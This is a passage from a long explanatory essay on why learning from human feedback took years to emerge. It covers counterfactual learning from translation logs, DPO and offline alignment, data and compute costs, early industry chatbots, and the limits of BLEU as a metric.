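OpenAI used larger models in 2020 and changed parts of the training algorithm, so better supervision does not explain all of the improvement. NVIDIA's datasets are further evidence that careful collection matters more than format. Wang and colleagues describe earlier tests of 70-billion-parameter reward models on difficult pairs of answers, where guessing would be right half the time. A model trained on NVIDIA's first set of ratings was right no more than 60% of the time, as was one trained on the crowd workers' comparisons that Anthropic published in 2022. A model trained on NVIDIA's second set of ratings was right over 80% of the time. The datasets contain different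 prompts and answers, but accuracy differed more between the two sets of ratings than between the first set and Anthropic's comparisons.

eBay could have replaced its five stars with a choice between two translations, and that would have removed the effect of strictness. It would not have told shoppers what to look for, and the company had no practical way to train them or to dismiss those who answered carelessly.

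## Did learning from the logs of deployed systems hold the work back?

eBay recorded only the translation its system had shown for each product title, so nobody could tell from the log whether customers would have preferred a different one. Researchers who wanted to learn from the users of real products had to expect logs like this. The logs made learning harder, but experiments from 2017 onwards show that researchers could overcome much of the difficulty, mainly by training a reward model.

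### Why companies show only one output

A system has to try another translation to find out whether it is better. This exploration means showing some customers a translation that is probably worse, so commercial services almost always show the most probable one. Updating a live system after every rating also has drawbacks. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017) pointed out in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* that it slows the service down and prevents the company from testing the new version before customers see it.

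Researchers accepted these limits because logs were free and grew with every customer, while reference translations required skilled translators. But learning from a log raises the counterfactual question of how customers would have rated a new system's translations in place of the old system's.

### How inverse propensity scoring uses a log

The usual way to answer this question is inverse propensity scoring. The propensity of an output is the probability with which the logging policy μ chose it. If the log has n entries, each with an input x, an output y and a reward δ, the estimated average reward of a new policy π is

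(1/n) Σ δ · π(y | x) / μ(y | x)

The fraction gives more weight to outputs that the new policy would choose more often than the old one did.

Suppose a sentence has two possible translations, A and B, with rewards of 0.5 and 0.9. The old system showed A 80 times and B 20 times, and a new system would show A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time. Each record of A is weighted by 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and each record of B by 0.8/0.2 = 4. The estimate is (80 × 0.25 × 0.5 + 20 × 4 × 0.9) / 100 = 0.82, which equals the average reward the new system would get.

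If the old system had always shown A, the log would contain 100 records of A, each with a weight of 0.2, and the estimate would be 0.10. The missing 0.72 comes from B, and no weighting can recover it because the log has no records of B. Langford and colleagues showed in 2008 that this kind of learning is impossible unless the logging system explores enough.

### A log of three translations

Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, tried to learn from such logs anyway. A system that always shows its most probable output has a propensity of 1 for everything in the log, so the formula becomes

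(1/n) Σ δ · π(y | x)

They called this objective deterministic propensity matching. Suppose the log contains translations of three different sentences, with rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Because each translation belongs to a different sentence, their probabilities don't have to add up to 1, and the objective is highest when all three probabilities are 1. Training therefore raises the probability of even the translation with a reward of 0.1, and lowers the probability of every other translation of that sentence, including better ones.

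Self-normalisation prevents this by dividing by the sum of the probabilities:

Σ δ · π(y | x) / Σ π(y | x)

If the three translations have equal probabilities, the result is their average reward, 0.5, whether each probability is 1 or 0.01. Putting all the weight on the best translation gives 0.9. Making the worst translation more probable now lowers the result.

Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler proved that this objective is also flawed. It reaches its maximum of 0.9 whenever the best translation has any probability above zero and the other two have none. Training may therefore leave the best translation rare while eliminating a decent one with a reward of 0.5. The decent translation's probability then goes to other translations of the same sentence, which may be worse. Stopping training early can limit the damage.

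Another remedy is to subtract the running average of the rewards from each reward, as in REINFORCE, so that training makes the worst translation less probable. In the eBay study, Kreutzer and colleagues found this especially useful when rewards were noisy. But it doesn't show which translation should replace a bad one.

### Scoring translations that nobody has rated

A reward model can estimate which replacement would be better. The doubly robust objective combines its estimates with the real rewards in the log:

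(1/n) Σ [ (δ − r(x, y)) · π(y | x) + Σ r(x, y′) · π(y′ | x) ]

Here r is a reward model trained on the log, and the inner sum covers possible translations y′ of the sentence, including ones that nobody has rated. The term before that sum corrects the reward model's error on the logged translation.

Suppose a user gave the logged translation a reward of 0.1, while the reward model predicts 0.3 for it and 0.7 for an alternative. Training uses the user's reward for the logged translation, (0.1 − 0.3) + 0.3 = 0.1, and the predicted 0.7 for the alternative. It therefore shifts probability to the alternative, although no user has seen it.

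Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler combined this idea with self-normalisation and tested the combination on statistical translation systems. They adapted a German-to-English system to TED talks and a French-to-English system to news, using BLEU scores as simulated ratings.

| Training | BLEU, TED talks | BLEU, news |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.76 | 25.27 |
| Self-normalised objective | 23.43 | 26.21 |
| With a reward model | 24.17 | 26.32 |
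| With a reward model, its influence adjusted | 24.78 | 26.40 |
| Reference translations | 25.58 | 28.08 |

The reward model tripled the gain on TED talks, even though its predictions for individual sentences were off by 15 BLEU points on average. It helped only a little on news.

The researchers also created logs with exploration, by sampling translations instead of always taking the most probable one. On TED talks, the best gain was 2.09 points with exploration and 2.02 without. This is the most direct test of whether a lack of exploration held learning back, and exploration made almost no difference.

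They suggest that a log contains some exploration even when the system never experiments, because the same word appears in many sentences and the system translates it differently depending on the words around it. Ratings can then show which translation suits which context. But these systems had only 12 or 14 weights to learn, compared with millions in a neural network, so a little variation may have been enough.

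Kreutzer and colleagues ran similar simulations with neural systems in the eBay study. On product titles, a system that tried new translations and received BLEU scores for them improved from 28.38 to 31.78. Learning from a fixed log with a reward model reached 31.11, about four-fifths of that gain. On news, where the starting score was 27.55, learning from the log with a reward model reached 28.20, trying new translations reached 28.02, and training on reference translations reached 32.48. Having only a single score per translation therefore limited the news system much more than being unable to try new translations.

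### People's judgements of database queries

eBay's star ratings had taught the system nothing, but people's judgements in a log could be useful if the question was clear. Lawrence and Riezler (2018), in *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, showed this with a semantic parser, a program that turns a question into a database query. Theirs answered questions about OpenStreetMap, a map of the world that volunteers maintain.

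Most people can't write such queries, and checking the answers can be just as hard. The database listed 951 hotels in Paris, for example, too many for someone to count. The researchers therefore turned each query into simple statements, such as the town it searched and the kind of place it looked for, and asked people to mark each statement right or wrong. Marking took 16.4 seconds per query on average and showed which parts of the query were wrong, so the parser could learn from the correct parts.

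Nine recruited users judged 995 queries, one per question, and each query was judged only once, as in a real log. The researchers also simulated judgements of 22,765 queries by comparing them with the correct queries. The table shows F1 scores, out of 100, for the parser's answers.

| Training | F1, human judgements | F1, simulated judgements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.45 | 57.45 |
| Imitating only fully correct queries | 57.79 | 63.22 |
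| One reward for each query | 58.04 | 61.80 |
| Rewards for each part of a query | 58.11 | 63.85 |
| Rewards for each part, self-normalised | 58.44 | 64.41 |

Self-normalisation needs the current probability of every logged output, and recomputing them all after each update of a neural network would take too long. Lawrence and Riezler recalculated the sum of these probabilities four times per pass through the log and used the latest value between recalculations.

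The gain from human judgements was only one point, but it was statistically significant, and the parser achieved it without exploration. Most of the corrections were to the kind of place the parser searched for. For example, it learned to search for florists instead of retail areas when someone asked for a florist in Manchester. The larger simulated log brought a gain of seven points. Some of the difference may be because the simulated judgements had no errors, as well as because there were more of them.

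### How hired raters made exploration cheap

A company that hires raters can try out different answers without risking its customers' goodwill. A contractor who reads a bad answer loses a little time, and the judgement is still useful for training. A contractor can also judge several answers to the same prompt. OpenAI took most of its prompts from its product's logs, but contractors ranked newly generated answers.

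The rankings were fixed by the time reinforcement learning began. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) cites InstructGPT when defining the offline setting, in which a model learns from preferences that people have already given. But the reward model kept scoring new answers during training, which is why *Interactive Natural Language Processing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a simulated user.

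In their 2020 overview of learning from logs, Kreutzer and colleagues suggested first training a reward model on human feedback, because this was arguably an easier problem, and then using it to provide unlimited feedback on new outputs. They also discussed starting with supervised training. Together, these are the recipe's main training steps in the right order, although OpenAI had already used them for summaries.

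Like the translation system of 2018, it lacked the KL penalty and a large general-purpose language model. It still relied on feedback from the product's users, and Kreutzer and colleagues considered it "unrealistic to expect anything else than bandit feedback" from them. A reward model trained on such a log has to estimate the value of outputs unlike any that users have seen. The MIT chatbots had run into a similar problem when Q-learning overvalued replies that nobody had tried. Kreutzer and colleagues warned that researchers had yet to measure how much bias a reward model would introduce.

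### Learning directly from a fixed set of comparisons

Later work showed that language models can learn from human preferences without generating new text during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

DPO uses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each reference probability ρ(y | x) by exp(r/c) and rescales the results. Solving for the reward gives

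r(x, y) = c · log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)) + c · log Z(x)

Calculating the rescaling factor, Z(x), would require summing over every possible answer, but it is the same for all answers to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z(x) cancels out. Developers can then train the policy directly on people's choices, using the policy's own probabilities as the reward model.

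Suppose training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one, compared with the reference. With c = 1, the difference in reward is log 2 − log 0.5 = log 4, so the policy's predicted probability that a person will choose the preferred answer is 80%. Training increases this prediction by making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Raising both answers' probabilities by the same factor leaves the prediction unchanged, so DPO avoids the flaw that made deterministic propensity matching raise the probability of every logged translation.

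With models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising text and answering single questions. So offline learning alone was not a barrier to training an assistant. But DPO normally learns from human choices between pairs of answers sampled from the starting model. A log like eBay's has only one output per input, so it can't supply those pairs.

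### Do models learn better from new answers?

Offline training still has a drawback. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared it with online training, in which the model generates new answers as it learns. Both methods used the same loss function and started from the same human comparisons. The offline model learned directly from those comparisons, while the online model learned from new answers judged by a preference model trained on them.

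Online training gave better results on all four datasets when both models had the same KL divergence from the reference model. The advantage was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for chatbot conversations and harmlessness. A separate preference model, rather than people, scored the results.

Tang and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested several explanations for why offline training did worse than online training. Neither the variety nor the quality of the offline answers convincingly explained the gap, and larger models did not close it. The models trained offline were better at picking the preferred answer from a pair but worse at writing answers. Offline training improved when the answers in the dataset resembled those of the starting model, which makes the data more like the first stage of online training. A company's old log may therefore be less useful if its answers came from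 a system very different from the model being trained. Tang and colleagues did not test the most advanced models of the time.

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) traced part of the gap to the separate preference model. It compared ordinary DPO with an iterative version that trains a preference model on the same comparisons, uses it to pick the best and worst of several new answers, and applies DPO to those pairs. After three rounds, the iterative version had an average win rate of 72.7%, compared with 63.3% for ordinary DPO. The models had 2.8 billion parameters, and another reward model, rather than people, judged the answers.

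The separate preference model predicted the judge's choices more accurately than the DPO policy, though both learned from the same data. When the researchers randomly reversed comparisons, the policy could memorise the random results but the preference model could not. This suggests that a DPO policy fits noise in its data more easily than a separate preference model does.

The researchers then trained a policy on the preference model's estimated probabilities for the original pairs, without generating new answers. This policy had a win rate of 68.0%, which closed about half of the gap. A reward model can therefore help even when training stays offline, as one did in the 2017 translation simulations.

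The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that generating new answers can reveal mistakes missing from a fixed dataset, but can't by itself teach behaviour that a model almost never shows.

Online training also depends on reliable feedback. Zhang and colleagues repeated their comparison after reversing some of the preferences:

| Preferences reversed | Ordinary DPO | DPO with estimated probabilities | Iterative DPO |
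|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 11.3% |

With 45% of preferences reversed, iterative DPO made the model much worse than before training. The preference model had learned very little about good answers, and each round trained the policy further on the preference model's mistakes. eBay's reward model similarly favoured translations with serious errors. Generating more translations would not have solved that problem, because the same unreliable star ratings would still have determined which ones the system learned from.

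## Did universities lack the data and the compute?

eBay's star ratings were unreliable, but there were plenty of them. Its 148,000 ratings outnumber the comparisons OpenAI collected for its 2020 work on summaries by more than two to one. Universities may still have lacked other resources, because an assistant also takes computing power, first to pretrain a language model and then to train it on people's judgements.

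### How many judgements each study collected

| Study | Task | Feedback | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2016 | Questions about films | Comments on 10,000 answers | Crowd workers |
| Kreutzer and colleagues, 2018 | Product titles | 148,000 star ratings of 69,412 titles; 164,065 searches | eBay's customers |
| Kreutzer and colleagues, 2018 | TED talks | Ratings of 800 translations; comparisons of the same translations in 400 pairs | 30 students |
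| Lawrence and Riezler, 2018 | Map queries | Judgements of 995 queries | Nine recruited users |
| Hancock and colleagues, 2019 | Small talk | 60,000 suggested replies | Crowd workers |
| Jaques and colleagues, 2020 | Open conversation | 46,061 exchanges, few with votes | People chatting online |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Story continuations and summaries | 5,000 judgements for a style; 60,000 for summaries | Hired workers |
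| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Summaries | 64,832 comparisons | Trained contractors |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Requests of many kinds | Rankings for 33,207 prompts; demonstrations for 12,725 | About 40 contractors |

These totals count different things. The InstructGPT rankings, for example, contain at least 199,000 pairs, but pairs from the same ranking overlap. The data OpenAI released from its summary project is also larger than the paper's count. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), which reanalyses that data, uses 92,842 comparisons from the training portion and 84,625 from the validation portion.

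eBay and the MIT group had about as much raw feedback as OpenAI had for summaries. Their problem was that each item revealed little about quality. The MIT group suspected that its log was too small, but a longer one would have contained more of the same weak signals.

The 2018 study with students had too few judgements, as its simulations had shown. Kreutzer and colleagues called the number of ratings people can supply in a reasonable time "tiny" compared with the millions of sentences used to train a translation system.

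The number of judgements needed depends on the task. When Ziegler and colleagues trained models to continue stories in a given style, people chose the model trained on 20,000 judgements over the one trained on 5,000 only 52% or 53% of the time. In 2019, Böhm and colleagues trained a reward model on ratings of 2,500 summaries. People preferred the resulting system to one trained on ROUGE, an automatic score for summaries.

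A larger model can also make up for fewer human comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of several sizes on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. At those rates, making the model four times as large raises accuracy slightly more than collecting eight times as many comparisons.

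### What hired raters cost

*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports paying 26 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers $18 an hour for 2,000 comparisons and 4,000 ratings of language models' answers. The total cost was $1,000, or about 17 cents per judgement. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated 67 cents for a human comparison. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook with later updates, puts the price in 2026 at $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt.

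OpenAI's 64,832 comparisons would cost between $11,000 and $65,000 at 17 cents to $1 each. OpenAI may well have paid more, because the work took thousands of hours and its contractors needed training. The researchers wanted to test whether spending the same amount of labour on writing demonstrations would work as well, but considered it too expensive.

These are large sums for a translation group that could recruit students, but a research grant could cover them.

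### What each stage of InstructGPT cost in compute

Researchers measure large training runs in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. If a graphics processor performs 30 trillion operations a second in practice and rents for $1.50 an hour, a petaflop/s-day takes about 33 processors running for a day and costs roughly $1,200.

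| Stage, for the 175-billion-parameter model | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining | Cost at the assumed rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% | $4.4 million |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% | $5,900 |
| Reinforcement learning, with original text mixed in | 60 | 1.6% | $72,000 |

The first two columns of numbers come from Ouyang and colleagues, who give no separate figure for training the reward model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that this took about 0.2% as much compute as pretraining. That seems high, since it would be more compute than was used to fine-tune a model 29 times as large. Even if the estimate is right, everything after pretraining took only about 2% as much compute as pretraining.

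Training a smaller model on feedback cost even less. Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days (40 GPUs for eight days) to train their 6.7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, which comes to about $11,500 at the assumed rental price. A well-equipped university group could have paid for that, but could not have pretrained GPT-3.

But the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT had shown that an assistant did not need to be as large as GPT-3. OpenAI trained every version of GPT-3 on the same amount of text, so the compute is proportional to the size of the model. Pretraining the base model for the smallest InstructGPT would therefore have taken about 27 petaflop/s-days, or $32,000 at the assumed rental price. Pretraining the 6-billion-parameter base model for the reward model would have added about $150,000.

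A few academic laboratories could have found that much money, though they would have had to spend it before anyone knew the method worked. They could also have used free models, code and data. OpenAI's 2019 experiments used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which anyone could download. Ziegler and colleagues published some of their human judgements and their training code, though the code worked only with a 124-million-parameter version. A year later, OpenAI released its comparisons of summaries.

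Universities also lacked customers who sent in requests. OpenAI's customers supplied 26,584 of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model, about 80% of the total. A university would have had to run a popular service to get such prompts, or invent realistic substitutes.

### Companies that had the models and the money

Google and Facebook had large chatbots by 2020, but neither company trained them with the recipe later used for AI assistants. This suggests that money and computing power were not the only obstacles.

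Google's Meena, announced in January 2020, had 2.6 billion parameters and learned from public conversations on social media. Crowd workers judged whether its replies made sense and were specific to the conversation. It scored 79% on the average of these two measures, compared with 86% for people. Google used these judgements only to evaluate Meena, not to train it. Across the versions Google tested, the better a model predicted the next word, the higher people scored its replies, so improving ordinary training looked sufficient.

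Facebook released BlenderBot three months later, in versions with up to 9.4 billion parameters. It pretrained them on Reddit discussions and fine-tuned them on conversations that crowd workers had written to show personality, knowledge and empathy. Such supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations is the second step of the recipe. In a test, 75% of people said they would rather talk to BlenderBot than to Meena.

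Facebook's researchers collected these choices using a method for comparing whole conversations that some of them had published in 2019. Stiennon and colleagues cite that method to support their decision to collect comparisons. Facebook had large models, demonstrations and a tested way to gather comparisons, but used them only to evaluate its chatbots. It turned to large-scale feedback from the public in 2022 with BlenderBot 3.

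Google's LaMDA, described in January 2022, came much closer to the recipe. Its largest version had 137 billion parameters, close to GPT-3's size. Crowd workers labelled about 121,000 turns of conversation for quality (whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting) and another 48,000 for safety. Google trained LaMDA to predict these labels as well as to write replies. In use, LaMDA generated several candidate replies, discarded those it predicted to be unsafe, and gave the user the remaining one with the highest predicted quality. Google also used the predictions to select 800,000 good turns from the pretraining conversations and fine-tuned the model on them.

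LaMDA had the equivalent of a reward model, trained on absolute ratings, but no reinforcement learning. That omission may not have mattered much, because Stiennon and colleagues found that choosing the best of many summaries gave about the same quality as reinforcement learning when both reached the same average reward. A bigger difference was that Google's workers judged replies as conversation, while OpenAI's contractors judged them as answers to a customer's request.

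These companies had far more computing power than any university, so resources alone were not enough. Their work is weaker evidence on whether resources were necessary, because the companies never tried to build an assistant without them.

### What happened when capable models became available

In February 2023, Meta gave researchers access to LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Less than three weeks later, a group at Stanford University released Alpaca, which could follow many kinds of instruction. Meta had used about 82,000 GPU-hours to pretrain the 7-billion-parameter model that Alpaca started from, while Stanford's fine-tuning took 24 GPU-hours.

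The Stanford group generated its training examples with one of OpenAI's models. It gave the model 175 tasks written by people as a starting point, and the model produced 52,000 instructions with answers for under $500. Five of the students who built Alpaca, the model trained on these examples, then compared it with the OpenAI model in a small blind test. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89.

Other projects that year combined human and machine feedback in different proportions:

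| Project | Starting model | Contribution from people | Contribution from stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, March 2023 | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 175 starting tasks | 52,000 instructions and answers |
| OpenAssistant, April 2023 | LLaMA, 30 billion, and others | 161,443 messages and 461,292 quality ratings from over 13,500 volunteers | None intended |
| AlpacaFarm, May 2023 | LLaMA, 7 billion | About 10,000 comparisons | Demonstrations from Alpaca; simulated comparisons |
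| Zephyr, October 2023 | Mistral, 7 billion | No new judgements | About 200,000 conversations; scores for answers to 64,000 prompts |

AlpacaFarm, also from Stanford, let researchers compare training methods by using language models to imitate human raters at about a fiftieth of the cost. The Stanford group then checked the results with people. Reinforcement learning on human comparisons raised their model's win rate against the same OpenAI model from 44% to 55%. A university group had therefore reproduced the main steps of the recipe and found that adding training on comparisons worked better than training on demonstrations alone.

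Hugging Face trained Zephyr without human raters. It first trained the model on conversations written by one OpenAI model, then applied DPO, which learns directly from comparisons, to preferences from another, GPT-4. On a test that GPT-4 also scored, Zephyr did better than the 70-billion-parameter chat model that Meta had trained with human feedback.

These projects show how much the lack of a capable starting model had held universities back. But they do not show that an assistant can be built without a large investment in human feedback. The smaller projects benefited from such an investment indirectly, because their examples and scores came from models that OpenAI had already trained on human feedback. OpenAssistant is the clearest exception, but its thousands of volunteers joined after ChatGPT had made the idea famous.

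ChatGPT had also removed much of the uncertainty about whether the method worked. Open models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters had been available since 2021 and early 2022, respectively, but the wave of open assistants began only after ChatGPT's release. Better models, a cheap source of examples and proof that the method worked all arrived within a few months, so their effects are hard to separate.

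### The gap in 2025 and 2026

For small models, human judgements have become more expensive than computing. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 school mathematics examples in about an hour, on a processor that rents for $1.75 an hour. It saved computing by training only a small set of added parameters. The paper estimates that human annotation costs 50 cents to $1 per example, which comes to $5,000 to $10,000 for 10,000 examples. A language model could annotate them for $10 to $100.

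Groups with little money therefore still rely on judgements from models. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) describes human feedback as usually unaffordable for the open-source community. The team trained a preference model on public datasets and used it in place of people to judge new answers. They were encouraged by earlier work in which a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters had successfully guided several rounds of training.

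Open groups can now run complete post-training pipelines this way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, from the non-profit institute Ai2, and Hugging Face's SmolLM 3, which all use DPO. NVIDIA buys human preferences from Scale AI and mixes them with feedback from language models. The book notes that researchers have not yet established where machine feedback works better than human feedback, and buying enough human judgements to find out is expensive.

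The largest companies have meanwhile increased the compute they use after pretraining. InstructGPT's post-training took about 2% as much compute as its pretraining. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in December 2025 that the figure for its V3.2 model was more than 10%. University researchers can study these methods on models with a few billion parameters, but they can rarely check whether the results hold at the scale these companies use.

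## Did automatic metrics and narrow tasks point researchers elsewhere?

Facebook paid people to compare its chatbots, but used their answers only to measure progress. Translation researchers seldom needed people even for that, because they had BLEU, a score that a computer can calculate in seconds. If the goal is a higher BLEU score on a single task, researchers can use BLEU itself as the reward and have little reason to pay for human judgements. This explanation fits translation well but dialogue badly, because no automatic score for conversation worked.

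### How BLEU scores a translation

Researchers at IBM introduced BLEU in the early 2000s. It measures how many of a translation's word sequences, one to four words long, also occur in a human reference translation. If the reference is "The minister resigned on Monday after the vote" and a system writes "The minister resigned on Monday before the vote", seven of the system's eight words match, even though it reverses the order of events.

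| Words in a row | Sequences in the translation | Also in the reference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 |

BLEU is the fourth root of the product of these shares. Here it is 0.59, or 59 on the usual scale of 100. A penalty lowers the score of translations shorter than the reference. "The minister resigned on" would score 100 without the penalty, because all its sequences match, but scores 37 with it.

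The translation that scored 59 gets the order of events wrong. "After the vote, the minister stepped down on Monday" has the right meaning but scores 0 because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference. Researchers usually add up the matches over a whole test set before calculating BLEU, so a few paraphrases like this lower the score only slightly. Doddington (2002) found a very strong correlation between BLEU and human assessments of the machine translation systems in two American evaluations. The correlation was much weaker for translations by professionals.

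Reinforcement learning, however, needs a reward for each sentence, and that is where BLEU is least reliable.

### Why the field kept using BLEU

Automatic metrics let researchers see quickly whether a new idea helps. According to *Scalable Machine Translation in Memory Constrained Environments* (2016), they also make it cheap to compare systems from different groups, as long as the groups use the same training and test data. A group that relied on human judges would have had to pay for a new evaluation after every change.

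*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) reviewed 769 conference papers from 2010 to 2020 that compared translation systems. BLEU scores appeared in 98.8% of the papers and were the only evaluation, automatic or human, in 74.3%. Among papers from 2019 and 2020, BLEU was the only evaluation in 82.1%. Researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics during the decade, but 89% of these never appeared in another translation paper at the same conferences.

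Marie and colleagues suspect that researchers stayed with BLEU partly to compare their results with earlier work. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of papers copied scores from previous publications. Reviewers could also ask for BLEU, and one was "rather suspicious" of a paper that reported a different metric instead.

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn warned in 2006 that the field relied too much on BLEU. They argued that a higher score was neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation, and hoped researchers would revisit work that had looked unpromising only because it did not raise BLEU. Training on human judgements could easily look unpromising for the same reason. If raters reward a natural paraphrase and the system learns to produce it, the system's BLEU score may fall.

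### BLEU as both reward and test

In most of the translation experiments of 2016 and 2017, researchers simulated human ratings with BLEU scores and used BLEU again to measure what the system had learned. BLEU only compares a translation with reference translations, so these experiments couldn't show whether people would teach a system anything that the references don't contain.

Kreutzer and colleagues described their 2018 study with students as "leaving the safe harbor of simulations". But they too measured the final translations with BLEU and two other automatic metrics, and did not ask anyone to compare translations from before and after training.

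### Google's experiment with reinforcement learning

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) described the network that Google was preparing for its translation service. The researchers first trained it on reference translations, then used reinforcement learning to raise its BLEU score. They also asked people to rate its translations.

Because BLEU works poorly on single sentences, they used a related reward called GLEU. It counts the sequences of one to four words that the output shares with the reference, divides that count separately by the total number of such sequences in the output and in the reference, and takes the lower result. In the example above, the correct paraphrase gets 0.40 instead of 0, but the wrong translation still scores higher, at 0.65.

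For each sentence, the researchers estimated the average reward from 15 sampled translations and subtracted it from each translation's reward. They also kept some ordinary training on reference translations to stabilize learning. For English to French, this stage took about three days, after six days of supervised training on 96 graphics processors.

They then combined eight networks and had people fluent in both languages rate translations of 500 sentences from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

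| English-to-French translation | BLEU | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older statistical system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

Reinforcement learning raised BLEU by 0.81 points but barely changed the human rating. Wu and colleagues offered three possible reasons: the human evaluation may have used too few sentences (500), the BLEU gain may have been too small for people to notice, or BLEU may not match what people value. For English to German, BLEU rose only from 26.20 to 26.30.

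Some of the gain from reinforcement learning also overlapped with the gain from a simpler change, which adjusted the search for the best translation so that it no longer favoured short outputs or skipped parts of the source. Reinforcement learning added 1.7 BLEU points on the English-to-French development set without these adjustments, but only 0.8 with the best adjustments for each system.

Google left reinforcement learning out of its later experiments on production data, where the new network still made about 60% fewer errors than the old system. Other researchers could reasonably have concluded that reinforcement learning was not worth the trouble, although Google had tested it only with a reward based on matching words. Google already had bilingual raters, but it used their scores to evaluate the trained network, not to train it. OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries later showed that training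 on human judgments could make a large difference.

### People as judges of the finished systems

Translation researchers also had people judge translations every year at WMT, a conference with a competition in which teams translate the same texts. *What is a Better Translation?* (Koehn, 2011) reviewed six years of these evaluations, which used both automatic and manual measures. For many years, WMT's judges ranked several translations of the same sentence, much as OpenAI's contractors later ranked answers. The organisers used the rankings to compare systems and test new metrics, while the teams mostly kept training their systems on reference translations.

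These evaluations repeatedly showed that BLEU could be wrong. In the 2020 competition, one Japanese-to-English system beat its nearest rival by 1.1 BLEU points, but the human judges put the rival first. Marie and colleagues note that most papers would treat a lead of that size as clear evidence that a system is better. The students' ratings in 2018 had also raised BLEU by 1.1 points. That gain was statistically significant and the other two metrics rose as well, so it was probably not an artifact of the scoring, but it is unclear whether readers would have noticed it.

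Even the tests of BLEU against human judgement could mislead. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) found that a few outlier systems often made a metric look more trustworthy than it was. If one system is terrible, for example, people and the metric will both rank it last, which raises the correlation even if they disagree about all the good systems.

### References were a strong rival to feedback

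Translation researchers had another reason to neglect ratings, however good their metrics were. People had already translated enormous amounts of text for other purposes. Google used 36 million English-French sentence pairs from a public collection, and its private collections were 100 to 1,000 times as large.

In the 2018 study, Kreutzer and colleagues improved their general system by up to 7 BLEU points by training it on 153,000 sentence pairs from TED talks, compared with 1.1 points from 800 rated translations. The amounts of data are too different for a fair comparison between reference translations and ratings. But even exact simulated scores for every new translation improved the system by only 5.5 points.

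Ratings were therefore most attractive where references were scarce, as with eBay's product titles. Researchers with plenty of references could expect to gain more from a better network or more text than from ratings. OpenAI had no comparable archive of good answers to customers' requests, so it had to pay people to write demonstrations.

### Dialogue had no metric to rely on

Chatbot researchers borrowed BLEU from machine translation to score a chatbot's reply against the reply a person had given. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) showed in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* that this worked badly. In one example, someone suggests seeing a film. The person replying declines and proposes something active, while the chatbot agrees and mentions a new film about Turing. Both replies make sense, but the chatbot's gets a BLEU score of 0.

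The researchers took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a help forum for the Ubuntu operating system. Volunteers rated five replies to each conversation on a scale from 1 to 5. One of the five was written by a person, and another was picked at random. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means two sets of scores put the replies in the same order.

| Compared with human ratings | Twitter | Ubuntu |
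|---|---|---|
| BLEU, sequences of up to two words | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU, sequences of up to four words | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Ratings by another group of people | 0.95 | 0.96 |

None of the automatic metrics, including those that compare the meanings of individual words, correlated significantly with the volunteers' ratings of the Ubuntu replies. When a Twitter user wrote about feeling very sad, the word-meaning metrics gave a high score to the reply "i'm just so happy for you". The study covered only 100 replies per source, with one reference for each conversation, but the volunteers agreed too closely for unreliable ratings to explain the result.

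Liu and colleagues suggested training a model on human ratings to score new replies. It would effectively have been a reward model, but they wanted it for evaluation. They also worried that building it might be as hard as building a good chatbot.

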